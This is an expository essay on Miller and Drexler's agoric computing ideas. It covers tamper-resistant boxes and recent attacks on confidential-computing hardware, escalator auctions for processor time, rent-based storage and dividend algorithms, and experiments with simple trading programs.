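Miller and Drexler saw an advantage in a computer's ability to make its rules impossible to break. But the computer enforces mistakes just as strictly, whereas a court can cancel a sale based on fraud or error. Miller noted that hundreds of millions of dollars had disappeared overnight, with no recourse, because of simple bugs in smart contracts (programs that carry out agreements automatically) written by experts.

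Unlike someone who sells land, someone who sells information still has it, and the buyer can copy it and sell it again. Miller and Drexler therefore wanted objects to keep their knowledge encapsulated and sell answers. Customers could still save the answers, and Miller and Drexler expected knowledge to spread in the long run until its price fell close to the cost of computing.

Programs are information too. If a program runs on a customer's machine, the customer can copy it unless something in the hardware prevents it.

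### Opaque boxes

One way to prevent copying is to keep a program on a guarded machine, "in a vault if need be", and let customers send it requests over a network. Networks were slow and expensive in 1988, so Miller and Drexler also described an "opaque box" that would run other people's software securely on the customer's premises.

The box contains a processor, memory, a battery and sensors that detect any attempt to open it. Its memory holds the manufacturer's private key, a secret number that decrypts anything encrypted with the matching public key. An author encrypts a program with the public key and sends it to the customer, perhaps on a CD-ROM. The box decrypts and runs the program, and a branch of a bank inside the box handles the royalties. If the sensors detect tampering, the box erases its memory, including the key. The disks are outside the box because it could not erase them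 fast enough without violence. The box therefore encrypts everything it writes to them. Miller and Drexler thought the boxes would be worthwhile if they added no more than a few hundred dollars to the price of a computer.

Intel and AMD now sell server processors that do a similar job, called confidential computing. These processors encrypt the memory of protected software and produce an attestation, a signed report that lets a remote customer check that genuine hardware is running the right software. The usual arrangement reverses the 1988 one, since customers run their software on a cloud company's machines. In both cases, the owner of the software has to rely on hardware that somebody else controls.

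The opaque box keeps its working memory inside the sealed case, but a server's memory is in separate modules that anyone who opens the machine can reach. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which the attacker inserts a device between a memory module and its slot. Both exploit the processor's practice of encrypting the same data at the same address in the same way every time. In TEE.fail, the attacker records the encrypted traffic and works out secrets from it.

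In *DDRop* (2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues built a small board that an attacker can install in minutes and that drops writes to memory. The processor then reads old data, which still decrypts correctly, and cannot detect that it is out of date. On Intel machines, they used this to forge attestations. The manufacturers do not promise to stop such attacks. After the TEE.fail attack, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both treated physical attacks of this kind as out of scope, and AMD planned no fix.

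A sealed case would make it harder to install these devices, but other attacks need only software. *Mior* (2026) presents one against AMD processors. The cloud company's software redirects some of the chip's memory traffic to a device the attacker controls. The chip passes its startup checks even though important protections were never set up. The attacker can then read and change the customer's data or forge attestations. *SKYFALL* demonstrates another way for privileged software to extract data from protected AMD machines.

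*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how software alone can extract the secret from which one generation of AMD server chips derives its attestation keys. A similar theft would have been worse for the 1988 design. If every box from a manufacturer held the same private key, a thief who extracted it from one box could decrypt software meant for any of them.

*TEE Anchor* points out that guarded data centers resist physical attacks better, because these attacks require access to the machine. The hardware is therefore weakest on the premises of a customer who might gain by cheating, which is where Miller and Drexler most wanted to use it. They also suggested that a software company could run its programs on its own guarded servers. This avoids the problem, but customers then have to trust the company with their data.

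## How would programs bid for processor time?

Processor time is awkward to auction because a program waiting for a processor cannot run any instructions, so it cannot react to the price. Drexler and Miller compared the problem to "trying to auction wakeup pills to a sleeping crowd". Suppose a search program bids 6 units for a time slice and goes to sleep, and the price then stays at 8. The program loses every auction. It could win by raising its bid, but it would need a time slice to do that.

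In an ordinary first-come, first-served queue, every program joins at the back and eventually reaches the front, a guarantee programmers call non-starvation. But urgent work has to wait behind work that could be done tomorrow. Drexler and Miller wanted to keep the guarantee while letting programs pay for earlier turns.

Most familiar auctions require bidders to respond while the auction is under way. In an English auction, buyers outbid each other until only one is left. In a Dutch auction, the seller lowers the price until somebody accepts it, and in a double auction, buyers raise their offers while sellers lower theirs until they meet. A program would need the processor to take part in any of these. In a sealed-bid auction, it can submit a bid and stop running. Drexler and Miller chose the second-price form, so bidders don't have to guess what their rivals will bid. The search program's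 bid would still be stuck at 6, so they added a way for bids to rise automatically.

### The escalator auction

*Incentive Engineering* describes an auction house full of escalators, which its authors admitted was a strange image. Each escalator is a queue whose bids all rise at one fixed rate until they win. There is also a stationary escalator, where bids stay fixed. The auction works as follows:

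1. A program gives the auction house an opening bid, a choice of escalator and access to an account that will pay. It then goes to sleep.
2. At the start of each time slice, the auction house compares the top bids on all the escalators and picks the highest.
3. It charges the winner the amount of the second-highest bid, which may come from the same escalator.
4. The winner runs for one time slice. To run again, it has to place a new bid.

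Suppose a compiler starts with a bid of 2 units on an escalator that raises it by 3 each slice. A search program starts at 6 on an escalator that rises by 1, and a backup program places a fixed bid of 4. The search program wins the first slice and pays 4, the second-highest bid. By the next slice, the compiler's bid has risen to 5, so it wins and also pays 4. The backup program wins the third slice and pays nothing, because no other program is bidding. The auction house keeps two idle processes on the stationary escalator with bids of zero, so that when there are no other bidders, one can run and the other can set the price.

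The auction house does not have to keep updating the bids. Those on the same escalator rise together, so their order never changes. For each one, the auction house records the time at which the bid would have been zero, and works out its current value when needed:

bid = rate × (current time − recorded time)

On an escalator that raises bids by 2 per time slice, a bid that opens at 6 gets the same record as one that opened at zero three slices earlier, because the earlier bid has also reached 6.

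Grouping bids on escalators keeps the overhead low. Adding or removing a bid on an escalator that holds N bids takes time proportional to log N, so going from a thousand bids to a million only about doubles the time. Finding the two highest bids takes time proportional to the number of escalators, however many bids they hold. Drexler and Miller considered this overhead comparable to that of schedulers already in use.

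### Why a rising bid eventually wins

If the price has an upper limit, a steadily rising bid will eventually pass that limit. Drexler and Miller expected such a limit in an open system, because high prices would lead some programs to postpone their work and some machine owners to add processors. But if too many programs ignore the price, newcomers could keep outbidding a program already waiting. The auction house can prevent this by capping opening bids.

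Suppose starting bids are capped at 30 units and the fastest escalator raises a bid by 3 units per slice. A program that starts at zero on this escalator is bidding 33 after 11 slices. Any later bid starts at 30 or less and rises no faster, so it cannot overtake the program's bid. If five bids are still ahead, the program waits for at most five more slices. Bids on slower escalators have no such guarantee, because later bids on a faster one can pass them.

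The cap also limits how much urgency a program can express. Two programs that open at the cap look equally urgent, even if one has far more at stake, and both wait behind older bids that have risen above the cap. A higher cap helps urgent programs but lengthens the longest possible wait for everyone else. Drexler and Miller left as open problems the choice of cap, the number of escalators, their rates, and how to charge for storing records of bids.

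### Expense accounts

Programs mostly run because another program has requested something from them, so Drexler and Miller wanted the requesting program to pay. In their terms, an object that holds a reference to another object is a client, and the object it refers to is a consultant. A client includes access to its expense account in each request, and the consultant pays for the work from that account. If the consultant needs help from a third program, it passes along access to the same account.

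When a drawing program asks a shading program to shade a picture, the auction house by default charges the drawing program's account for each time slice, so the shading program makes neither a profit nor a loss. This default needs little attention from programmers, although programs must be able to distinguish requests from replies. The programming language Act 2 already passed access to processor time along with requests in the same way.

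A stranger's program may waste a client's money if it has open access to the client's account, so the client can instead create a new account for the request and put a limited sum in it. If a drawing program provides 5 units for shading that takes 7, however, the work stops unfinished and the 5 units may be wasted. A shading program that can predict it will need 7 units can guard against this by transferring them to its own account before it starts.

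A client that only needs to monitor its spending can send a shadow account, which passes each charge on to the real account and keeps a running total. The client can use that total to choose a supplier next time. Consultants can also set their own prices by drawing a fee from the client's account and paying their costs from another account. This lets them collect royalties, or charge less than cost to promote a new service.

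When a program places a bid, the auction house immediately withdraws enough from the program's account to cover the maximum cost of handling the bid. The program pays this cost even if its bid never wins. The auction house does not set aside the amount bid, so the account may be nearly empty by the time the bid reaches the top. If a bid has risen to 12 units and the account holds only 8, the auction house removes it and places a fixed bid of 8 on the stationary escalator. The program may then never run, so the guarantee against starvation covers only programs that can pay what they bid.

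### Charging small tasks at random

Even a simple withdrawal takes too much computation for the smallest processes. Drexler and Miller thought the auction might suit the tasks of Mach, an operating system of the time, but not the many lighter processes that can run inside each task. They suggested that a round-robin scheduler could buy time at auction and share it among the light processes, charging them at random.

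The scheduler checks which process is running at unpredictable moments, on average once every T units of time. It charges only that process, for T units at the current price. Suppose T is 100 milliseconds and the price is 2 units per millisecond, so each charge is 200 units. A process that runs for 5 milliseconds has about a 5% chance of being charged. Its average charge is therefore 10 units, the market price of 5 milliseconds, and it usually runs without any accounting.

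For a program that runs often and can afford an occasional large charge, only the average matters. A process that runs for 10 seconds in total will be charged 100 times on average, and usually between 80 and 120 times. But a small process with only 50 units cannot pay 200 if it is unlucky. The checks also have to be unpredictable, since a process that could predict a check could stop running just before it.

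### What share each program gets

The escalator rate determines how much time a program gets if it keeps returning with an opening bid of zero. If the price is steady at P, a bid that rises by R per slice takes P/R slices to reach it, so the program gets roughly R/P of the processor's time.

The price depends on how fast all the bids rise. Suppose two programs are on an escalator that rises by 3 units per slice, and four are on one that rises by 1. Together their bids rise by 2 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 10 units per slice. For the total to stay steady, each winner must remove 10 units on average, so the price settles near 10. Each fast program gets about 30% of the slices and each slow one gets about 10%.

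If each program starts a new bid as soon as it wins, and the fast programs win ties, the auction settles into this repeating pattern:

| Slice | Winner | Winning bid | Price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | Slow 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | Fast 2 | 12 | 9 |
| 4 | Slow 2 | 10 | 9 |
| 5 | Fast 1 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | Fast 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 7 | Slow 3 | 10 | 7 |
| 8 | Fast 1 | 9 | 8 |
| 9 | Fast 2 | 9 | 9 |
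| 10 | Slow 4 | 10 | 8 |

The winning bids average exactly 10, but the price averages 8.5, because winners pay the second-highest bid. The estimate in *Incentive Engineering* assumes enough bids for the two highest to be nearly equal.

By the same estimate, a program that gets a share of R/P at price P spends R units per slice whatever the price, so its escalator rate is in effect a fixed rate of spending. If twice as many programs join each escalator, the price doubles and each program gets half as much time. A scheduler could produce the same shares without money by giving each program a fixed weight.

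Drexler and Miller's default rule is for each program to place a zero bid on the fastest escalator. If every program follows it, they take equal turns, as under round robin, but they pay for their time. A program that spawns eight more processes to get more processor time therefore spends nine times as much, so its owner has a reason to ask whether the extra time is worth it.

### When programs respond to the price

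The market improves on fixed weights only if some programs change what they do when the price changes. Suppose one of the two fast programs does work worth only 4 units per slice to its owner, but by default pays more than 8. If it places a fixed bid of 4 instead, it stops running until the price falls, and no scheduler has to find out which work is worth least. The price for the others settles near 7, and the remaining fast program's share rises to about 43%, while each slow program gets about 14%.

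Programs can also choose how long to wait. A fast-rising bid reaches the price at a nearly random moment, which may be during a brief peak. A slow-rising bid is more likely to win when the price has dropped. Programs that keep returning to a slow escalator also buy more time when the price is low. For example, a program that spends 100 units in each period of 100 slices gets 20 slices when the price is 5 and 5 slices when the price is 20. It pays 200 units for 25 slices, or 8 each, although the average price was 12.5.

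A program that needs to run somewhat sooner can place a higher opening bid on a slow escalator. One that should sleep for a while can open below zero. For example, a program that opens at −30 and raises its bid by 3 per slice will wait at least 10 slices. For more complicated plans, a separate agent can wake up regularly and revise the bid.

Repeated sales complicate the case for second-price auctions, however. A bidder with only one chance to buy should bid what the item is worth to it, but another time slice goes on sale almost immediately. Suppose a compiler needs only one slice, which is worth 9 units to it, and expects to be able to buy one for 3 a moment later. Waiting would give it a gain of 6, so it should bid only 3 now. The compiler therefore has to forecast the price, though not any particular rival's bid.

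Owners also have more to lie about when their jobs take time. Porter's *Mechanism Design for Online Real-Time Scheduling* considers jobs whose self-interested owners can submit them late, exaggerate their length, or misstate their value and deadline. Bidders in the escalator auction never declare a length or a deadline, so they cannot lie about either, but the auction house cannot plan to meet their deadlines. Drexler and Miller suggested that a processor's owner could auction only some of the slices this way and sell the rest in advance to programs with deadlines.

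In *Evaluating the Impact of Inaccurate Information in Utility-Based Scheduling*, AuYoung, Vahdat and Snoeren cite potential increases of 100% to 1,400% in the value delivered to users from scheduling jobs by value instead of by traditional queues and priorities. They note that value-based schedulers are rarely used, perhaps because people worry that they are fragile. Users may not know what their jobs are worth, and a scheduler that relies on bad estimates will make poor choices.

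### Trusting the auction house

Another weakness of second-price auctions is that a seller who runs one can overstate the second-highest bid. Suppose a compiler bids 9 units and its nearest rival bids 6. The auction house can claim that the second-highest bid was 8.9 and keep the extra 2.9. Since the bids are hidden, the compiler cannot tell. As Akbarpour and Li point out, the economist William Vickrey saw in 1961 that second-price auctions need some arrangement to prevent this cheating, while first-price auctions are self-policing. Competing auction houses would help, because programs could leave one that was always expensive, but a little cheating would be hard to notice when prices change all the time.

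Dan Finlay proposed using the escalator for Ethereum, a blockchain whose users bid to have their transactions included in the next block. In *Another simple Gas fee model*, he credited the idea to Miller and Drexler. A user would choose a starting price, an increase per block and a maximum. If the going rate were 30, an offer that started at 20 and rose by 2 per block would reach it after five blocks, without the user having to raise it manually.

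Hotchkiss (2020), in *The 1.x Files*, wrote that the scheme would protect users from overpaying by charging them the second price. In an analysis for Deribit Insights, Hasu and Georgios Konstantopoulos replied that this was wrong, because Finlay's specification kept Ethereum's first-price rule. They argued that a second-price rule would not work if miners, who assembled the blocks, also kept the fees. Miners could fill blocks with high bids of their own to raise the price for everyone else.

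Hasu and Konstantopoulos still considered rising bids a small but solid improvement. Users were already raising their bids manually by clicking a button in their wallets to resend a transaction with a higher fee. Automatic increases would help patient users most. Someone pursuing an opportunity that would disappear within a block or two would have no time to start low, and would still bid well above the going rate to be safe.

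### Budgets and groups of processors

Bids reflect the value of work only if bidders value the money they bid. In an open system, users spend their own money. Where one organization owns everything and sets the budgets, a program with a large budget can outbid more important work. *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* describes the same difficulty with fixed weights. Users always ask for the highest weight, and when administrators set the weights themselves, they make mistakes and the work takes them a lot of time. Budgets do not settle how much each user should have. In Spawn, the later market for idle workstations, Waldspurger and colleagues treated currency as a form of priority.

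The escalator auction also sells time on each processor separately. Drexler and Miller suggested letting a program bid for several consecutive slices and having one auction house serve several processors. Neither change is enough for a simulation that must run on eight processors at once. Like a program that bids separately for a processor and memory, it may win only part of what it needs. Its bid for the last processor may keep rising, but by the time it wins, its slices on the other processors have passed.

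Bids for packages of resources would avoid this. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2025) describes a market at Google that accepts such bids. The market sells quotas for long-term use and leaves moment-to-moment scheduling to other software, so it has much more time to allocate resources than an auction that must pick a winner for every time slice.

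## How would rent for storage decide what is kept?

A program uses a time slice only briefly but may hold a block of storage for years, so Drexler and Miller wanted landlords to rent out storage and evict objects that could not pay. A consultant object can cover its rent by charging a retainer fee to its clients, the objects that hold references to it.

An object that is used often may not need retainer fees, because it can cover its rent by charging for each request. If a dictionary program pays 12 units of rent an hour and answers 60 requests in that time, an extra 0.2 units per request is enough. At the other extreme, Drexler and Miller imagined an object that holds plans for coping with an asteroid impact. Nobody has ever used it, but it could be very valuable one day, and until then only retainer fees can cover its rent.

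Under a rent system, an object is discarded as garbage if nobody pays for its storage, even if a running program can still reach it. Some programming languages already had strong pointers, which always keep an object in storage, and weak pointers, which give access to an object while it exists but don't keep it in storage. Drexler and Miller added the threshold pointer, whose holder pays rent up to a set limit. Three holders with limits of 5, 4 and 3 units a day can together keep an object whose rent is 12 units a day.

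Drexler and Miller still wanted programmers to be able to rely on strong pointers. If an unbroken chain of these pointers runs from a "well-funded" object, typically one that represents a human user, to another object, the second object should stay in storage for as long as that user is willing to pay.

Rent can also decide where an object is kept. Suppose space in main memory costs 11 units an hour more than space on disk, and clients pay 0.5 units extra for each fast answer. Main memory is the better location for an object that gets more than 22 requests an hour, and disk is better for the rest.

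### A dead loop across three companies

Suppose objects A, B and C are each on a different company's machine. A refers to B, B refers to C, and C refers to A. Nothing else refers to any of them, so all three are garbage. A collector that counts references will not reclaim them, because each object still has one reference to it. A collector that traces references from programs in use would need all three companies to take part.

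Another known method moved all the objects in such a loop onto one machine, where an ordinary garbage collector could detect that nothing outside the loop referred to them. But a company that sends an object to a machine it does not trust exposes the object's contents, including any capabilities.

Suppose objects A, B and C each have 20 units of money and pay 4 units of rent a day. B bills A, C bills B, and A bills C, for 4 units each. These fees only circulate, because each object receives as much as it pays, but rent takes 12 units a day out of the loop's total of 60. After five days all three objects are broke, and each landlord evicts its own tenant without any company having seen another's data or needed to know that the loop existed.

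If a program outside the loop needs A, it can pay A 12 units a day, and A and B can pass on enough in retainer fees to keep all three objects.

This works only if objects cannot create money, and it is slow if they have savings. With 4,000 units each, the three dead objects would stay in storage for nearly three years.

In a 1996 white paper, the software company Electric Communities described a collector that finds dead loops without using money. An object that may be garbage sends a query to the objects that refer to it, to check whether any program in use on their own machines needs them. Those that cannot reply yes forward the query to the objects that refer to them. In the example, A queries C, C queries B, and B queries A. The query has returned to A without a yes, so A is garbage. This method is simpler than rent, and a loop's savings do not delay it. But it relies on truthful replies,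 and whoever gave a false yes would keep another company's storage occupied and pay nothing.

Drexler and Miller thought payment was essential because without it, one party can force another to keep data and has no incentive to release it. *Resource Management in the Mungi Single-Address-Space Operating System* (Heiser, Lam and Russell, 1998) describes how this can happen on Unix, which counts each file against its owner's disk quota. A malicious user can create extra links to someone else's files in a directory that the owner cannot see. The owner then cannot delete the files, which keep using up the quota. A garbage collector would not remove them either, because the attacker's directory still refers to them. If storage were rented and the owner stopped paying, the attacker would have to pay to keep the files.

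### The rental auction

Landlords set the rent by auction. Each bid gives the number of blocks of storage requested for an object and the rent offered per block. The auction house fills the highest bids first and stops at the first one that does not fit in the remaining space. The rent offered in that bid becomes the rent for everyone.

Suppose a landlord has 10 free blocks:

| Object | Blocks wanted | Rent offered per block | Result |
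|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 4 | 9 | Moves in, 6 blocks left |
| Compiler | 3 | 7 | Moves in, 3 blocks left |
| Dictionary | 2 | 6 | Moves in, 1 block left |
| Picture cache | 3 | 5 | Does not fit, so the rent is 5 |
| Debugging log | 1 | 4 | Not served |

The three tenants each pay 5 units per block. The last block stays empty. The debugging log would fit, but its offer was below the rent.

Each tenant also sets a drop price, the rent at which it would rather leave. Suppose the tenants' drop prices equal their bids, and a simulation now offers 8 units per block for 3 blocks. The auction house sets aside the empty block and asks the dictionary, which has the lowest drop price, to raise that price or leave. If the dictionary leaves, it gets its unused rent back, and the simulation moves in. If the dictionary then bids 6 again, it is the highest unsuccessful bidder, so the rent rises to 6.

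When there are more requests than space, the space left empty is smaller than any rejected request. A landlord can therefore reduce waste by capping the size of each request. Drexler and Miller described a computer with 10 megabytes of main memory and a cap of 1%, or 100 kilobytes, on each request. At least 99% of the memory would then be in use. They assumed that an object needing more could acquire it 100 kilobytes at a time.

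However, an object that makes several bids may have a reason to hide some of its demand. Suppose a landlord has two blocks. Each is worth 10 units to a database, while a debugging log needs only one, which is worth 6 to it. If the database bids for both, the log's bid is rejected and sets the rent at 6 per block, so the database gains 8. If the database bids for only one, no bid is rejected and the rent is zero. The database then gains 10, but the log holds a block that is worth more to the database.

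This matters less in a large market, because one object's bids hardly affect the rent. Drexler and Miller did not expect rent to fall to zero, because free space would attract unlimited amounts of software, cached results and debugging records.

Tenants pay for each rent period in advance, along with a deposit for clearing the space when they leave, so a program can't use storage and disappear without paying. Most objects become garbage soon after a program creates them, so a new object should pay for short periods. One that has lasted a long time can save overhead by paying further ahead.

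### Sharing the rent among clients

If several clients refer to the same consultant, each is better off if the others pay to keep it. Splitting the rent equally does not solve this, because some clients can lower their share by using a middleman. Suppose three clients share a rent of $30, so each pays $10. If two of them send their requests through a middleman, the consultant has only two clients, the middleman and the third client, and bills each of them $15. The two behind the middleman then pay $7.50 each. To prevent this, the system would somehow have to stop objects from forwarding messages for each other.

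Drexler and Miller proposed treating a retainer fee as an investment. The consultant adds a surcharge to every use and pays the money as dividends to the clients that paid retainer fees. Clients that paid no retainer fee still pay the surcharge.

To set the surcharge, the consultant needs to estimate how often clients will use its services. The clients know most about this, but they may have reasons to lie. If they shared the rent equally and the consultant averaged their estimates, heavy users would claim enormous future use to push the surcharge toward zero, and light users would claim none to raise their dividends. If the consultant used the median instead, it would ignore a single heavy user among several light ones.

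Drexler and Miller also considered an auction in which the client that asked for the smallest surcharge would win the right to invest. But clients would then exaggerate their future use, so that rivals would expect more dividends and ask for a smaller surcharge.

### The dividend algorithm

The solution was to make each client's estimate determine its share of the fee as well as its surcharge. Suppose a consultant needs a fee F. One client reports that it will make N future uses, and the other clients' reports total M.

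- The client pays F·N/(N+M) now.
- Every later use, by anyone, costs a surcharge of F/(N+M).
- The client receives F·N/(N+M)² of each surcharge as a dividend.

If the client really makes n uses and the others make m, its net cost is

F·N/(N+M) + n·F/(N+M) − (n+m)·F·N/(N+M)²

Drexler and Miller illustrated this with a fee of 10 units, a client that will make five uses, and other clients that will also make five and say so. The client's cost depends on its own report as follows:

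| Uses reported | Share of fee | Surcharges paid | Dividends received | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.86 | 7.14 | 4.08 | 5.92 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 4.44 | 5.56 |

The client pays least when it reports its number of uses truthfully. In this example, its share of the fee and its surcharges always add up to 10, so its net cost depends only on the dividends it receives. If it reports too few uses, it gets too small a share of the dividends, and if it reports too many, it gets a larger share but the surcharge that funds them is smaller.

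In general, the cheapest report is

N = M(2n + m − M)/(M + m)

If the other clients report accurately, M equals m and the formula reduces to N = n. Each client therefore does best by reporting honestly as long as the others do. Every client then pays the same for each use, 1 unit in the example. A middleman gains nothing, because it has to report all its clients' uses and pay all their shares.

The surcharges all return to the clients as dividends, so together the clients always pay exactly F. When the client in the table reports only 2 uses, it pays 5.92 and the others, which reported accurately, pay 4.08 for the same number of uses, so they benefit from its mistake.

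An honest report is no longer quite the cheapest for a client if the other clients report their own use wrongly. Suppose the others report 2 uses but will make 5, and the client will also make 5. Its cheapest report is then about 3.7, which costs it 3.88 units, while the honest report of 5 costs 4.08. If the others slightly overstate their use, a client that accounts for most of the consultant's use pays less by overstating its own, while one that accounts for little of it pays less by understating.

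Drexler and Miller thought that a client would rarely know enough to exploit this, since it cannot directly infer the other reports. But a client that reported a different number each time could work out both F and M from two bills, if nothing else changed. It would still need to know how many uses the others would really make, and in the example above the lie saves only 0.2 units.

If the other clients report no use but will in fact use the consultant, the formula implies that the client should report almost none itself, which makes the surcharge and its expected dividends enormous. Drexler and Miller pointed out that real clients would not pay such a surcharge, because they could turn to a competitor or another copy of the consultant. A consultant that expected new clients could also invest in itself, as if it were one of them.

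Another problem with this simple version is that each new fee adds to the surcharge, which would grow forever. In the practical version, every client's claim to dividends shrinks steadily, so clients only have to predict their use over a limited period. If claims shrink by about 10% an hour, a client that makes 2 uses an hour should report 20. When use and rent are steady and the reports are honest, the surcharge settles at the hourly rent divided by the number of uses an hour. For example, if the rent is 12 units an hour and there are 6 uses an hour, the surcharge is 2 units.

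The clients also have to trust the consultant not to embezzle the dividends. Drexler and Miller suggested that programming environments supply standard accounting objects that could recognize and trust one another. People who distrust each other's programs would then have to trust whoever wrote those objects.

### Getting the money there in time

For its ordinary billing, an object uses the retainer-fee algorithm, which compares its cash with a target balance and bills its clients for the difference, in the shares set by the dividend algorithm. If a client underpays, the object reduces that client's dividends and bills the shortfall to the clients that paid in full. For example, if three clients owe 10 units each and one pays nothing, the object bills the other two another 5 each. Every extra round leaves out at least one client, so the billing soon ends.

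If the object still cannot pay its rent, it sends each of its clients an alert requesting the full amount. A client without enough money passes the alert on to its own clients, and so on until it reaches an object that can pay. Each alert has an identifier, so that an object in a loop can refuse one it has already received. Once a client pays, the object cancels its other requests and refunds any extra payments. If every client refuses, the object gives up its storage.

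The alert may come too late. Suppose an object is 40 references away from the user who would pay for it, and each message takes 50 milliseconds. The alert takes 2 seconds to reach the user's account, and the payment takes another 2 to come back. If the landlord gives 3 seconds' notice, it evicts the object even though the user had the money. An object can also handle only one alert at a time, which adds to the delay. Drexler and Miller said the greatest problem with alerts was the time they required, and they could not state the conditions under which an alert was sure to arrive in time.

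Alerts can also reveal something about who uses an object, even when its contents stay private. If an object receives the same alert from two of its consultants, it can tell that both depend on the same object in trouble.

Because alerts are expensive, Drexler and Miller suggested that an object might gamble before sending any. Suppose it has $50, owes $100 and has 10 clients, and each message costs $1. Alerting every client and paying the bill costs $110. If the object first bets its $50 on a fair coin, it has an even chance of winning and settling the bill at a cost of only $50. If it loses, it still has to send the alerts and pay the bill, which brings the total cost to $160. The average is $105, a saving of $5. Drexler and Miller admitted that the numbers were absurd, and they also described a more respectable alternative in which copies of the same program pool their cash as insurance.

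Objects would need fewer alerts if they kept enough cash in reserve, but a simple safety margin compounds when objects form a loop. If each of three objects in a loop requests 10% more from its client than its estimated spending, the request grows by a third each time around the loop, and after ten rounds it is more than 17 times as large. The base-demand algorithm avoids this by circulating cost estimates separately from the money. Each object adds its own rent to the estimates it gets from its consultants and divides the total among its clients according to their reported use.

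These estimates spread slowly, and in a loop they can be badly biased. Suppose the rents in a loop total 12 units a day, and the only outside client accounts for 10% of the use of one object in the loop. The other 90% of that object's estimate returns to it through the loop as a cost, so the estimate grows until it reaches 120. The outside client's share is then 12, which is correct. But if a new client arrives that will account for half of the use, its first estimate is 60, although it will never have to pay more than 12, and it may go elsewhere. The objects could correct the bias if they could detect the loop, but sharing enough information to do so would violate their privacy.

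Objects also gain by understating their costs. Drexler and Miller compared this to contractors who win a job with a low estimate and run over budget once it is too late for the customer to switch. They suggested that some system of rewards and penalties might give better estimates, but did not design one.

### Large objects and cheaper storage

Drexler and Miller acknowledged that the storage algorithms, unlike the escalator auction, would have much more overhead than conventional methods. Nobody would use them for the tiny cells from which Lisp programs build their data, but an entire Lisp system could pay rent and collect its own garbage internally in the usual way. The method suits large, long-lived objects that can make economic decisions and belong to people who do not fully trust each other.

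In *Re: Stash Collection*, a message to an online discussion group, Manning (1990) also expected that rent would often apply to whole applications or servers, just as a company does not pay rent on each office separately. He thought smaller payments could be worthwhile for temporary needs, just as the company pays for individual hotel rooms when its employees travel.

The scheme works best when eviction does not destroy anything. The landlord might clear a cached copy, or the object might move to slower storage or to an archive that charges a one-time entry fee. A late alert then causes a delay but no data loss. Drexler and Miller expected large objects to be moved more often than deleted.

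The idea of charging rent for storage predates the 1988 proposal. Heiser and colleagues traced it to the Monash Password Capability System of 1986, which attached money to every object and removed objects whose money could not cover the rent. Users had to make sure the objects they wanted to keep had enough money. Drexler and Miller added the auction, the retainer fees and the incentives to share costs honestly.

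Heiser and colleagues preferred something closer to the Monash design for their own operating system, Mungi. They suspected that Drexler and Miller's market would force programs to constantly "play the markets", for example by adjusting their caches whenever the rent changed. They objected mainly that the market needed accounting every time a program took or released storage. Mungi has a rent collector that runs in the background about once a day and charges each object's rent to a bank account, which receives a regular salary. Heavy taxes on large balances stop people from saving enough to buy out everyone else.

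Mungi uses a formula instead of an auction, and the formula keeps rent nearly constant until storage is almost full. With one possible setting, rent is 10% higher when the disks are half full than when they are empty, about 6 times as high when they are 80% full, and nearly 1,000 times as high at 90%. Users whose accounts are overdrawn keep their existing objects but cannot create new ones. Heiser and colleagues wanted people to decide what to delete, because a directory may still refer to a useless object, and only the object's users can tell that it is useless. They had built a prototype of the accounting system but could not yet assess its performance with real users.

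## Can programs trade well enough for such a market to work?

Auctions and rents allocate resources well only if the programs in them trade sensibly. Human markets have intelligent traders, but Miller and Drexler expected the first programs in a computational market to be much simpler than people. They conceded in *Markets and Computation* that an analogy to human markets was therefore not enough to make their case, so they had to ask how little a trader needs to know.

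### Markets with very simple traders

Their main evidence came from laboratory markets, which the economist Vernon Smith had made famous in 1962. Smith's volunteers traded in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both make offers. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) reused one of his designs. It has 11 buyers, each with a secret maximum price, and 11 sellers, each with a secret minimum. Both sets of prices run from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of $0.25. Supply and demand balance at $2, with six trades. If the right six pairs trade, they gain $7.50 in total, the most possible in this market. A market's efficiency is the share of that maximum its traders achieve.

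The volunteers weren't told that $2 was the balancing price, but over five rounds their average price rose from $1.80 to $2.03, and the typical distance from $2 fell from 11.8% to 3.5%.

Miller and Drexler pointed out that some of these experiments excluded many human abilities. The participants could not talk to each other, and they traded abstract tokens with no history. They did no sophisticated calculations and knew no economic theory. Spencer Star had run double auctions among programs with simple decision rules, and these were about as efficient as the ones with people.

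Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, used programs that bid at random but could not buy above their maximum price or sell below their minimum. This limit alone raised the market's efficiency close to 100%, although the programs had no strategy and learned nothing.

Smith's design shows why the limit matters. Without it, random bidding could eventually lead all 11 buyers and all 11 sellers to trade, and the total gain would be zero because the buyers' maximums and the sellers' minimums are the same 11 numbers. With the limit, random bids still favor the buyers who ought to trade. A buyer who can pay up to $3.25, and is equally likely to bid any amount up to that, has a 38% chance of bidding more than $2. The chance is 11% for a buyer who can pay up to $2.25 and zero for one who can pay only $1.75.

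Later work found that the result also depends on a particular market rule. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates the experiment and traces its success to a previously unnoticed assumption that, after each trade, the market cancels all the other offers and the programs draw new ones. A seller that happens to ask far too much therefore soon gets another chance. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes this assumption. Avoiding losses is then no longer enough for efficiency, and programs that learn do much better than random ones. With the assumption in place, learning makes the market slightly worse.

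More intelligence does not always help, either. *Trading Restrictions, Price Dynamics and Allocative Efficiency* describes markets of smarter programs that became more efficient when the rules limited the programs' freedom. Sunder (2023) concluded in *The importance of structural rationality* that some market outcomes hardly depend on the traders' intelligence, while others are sensitive to it.

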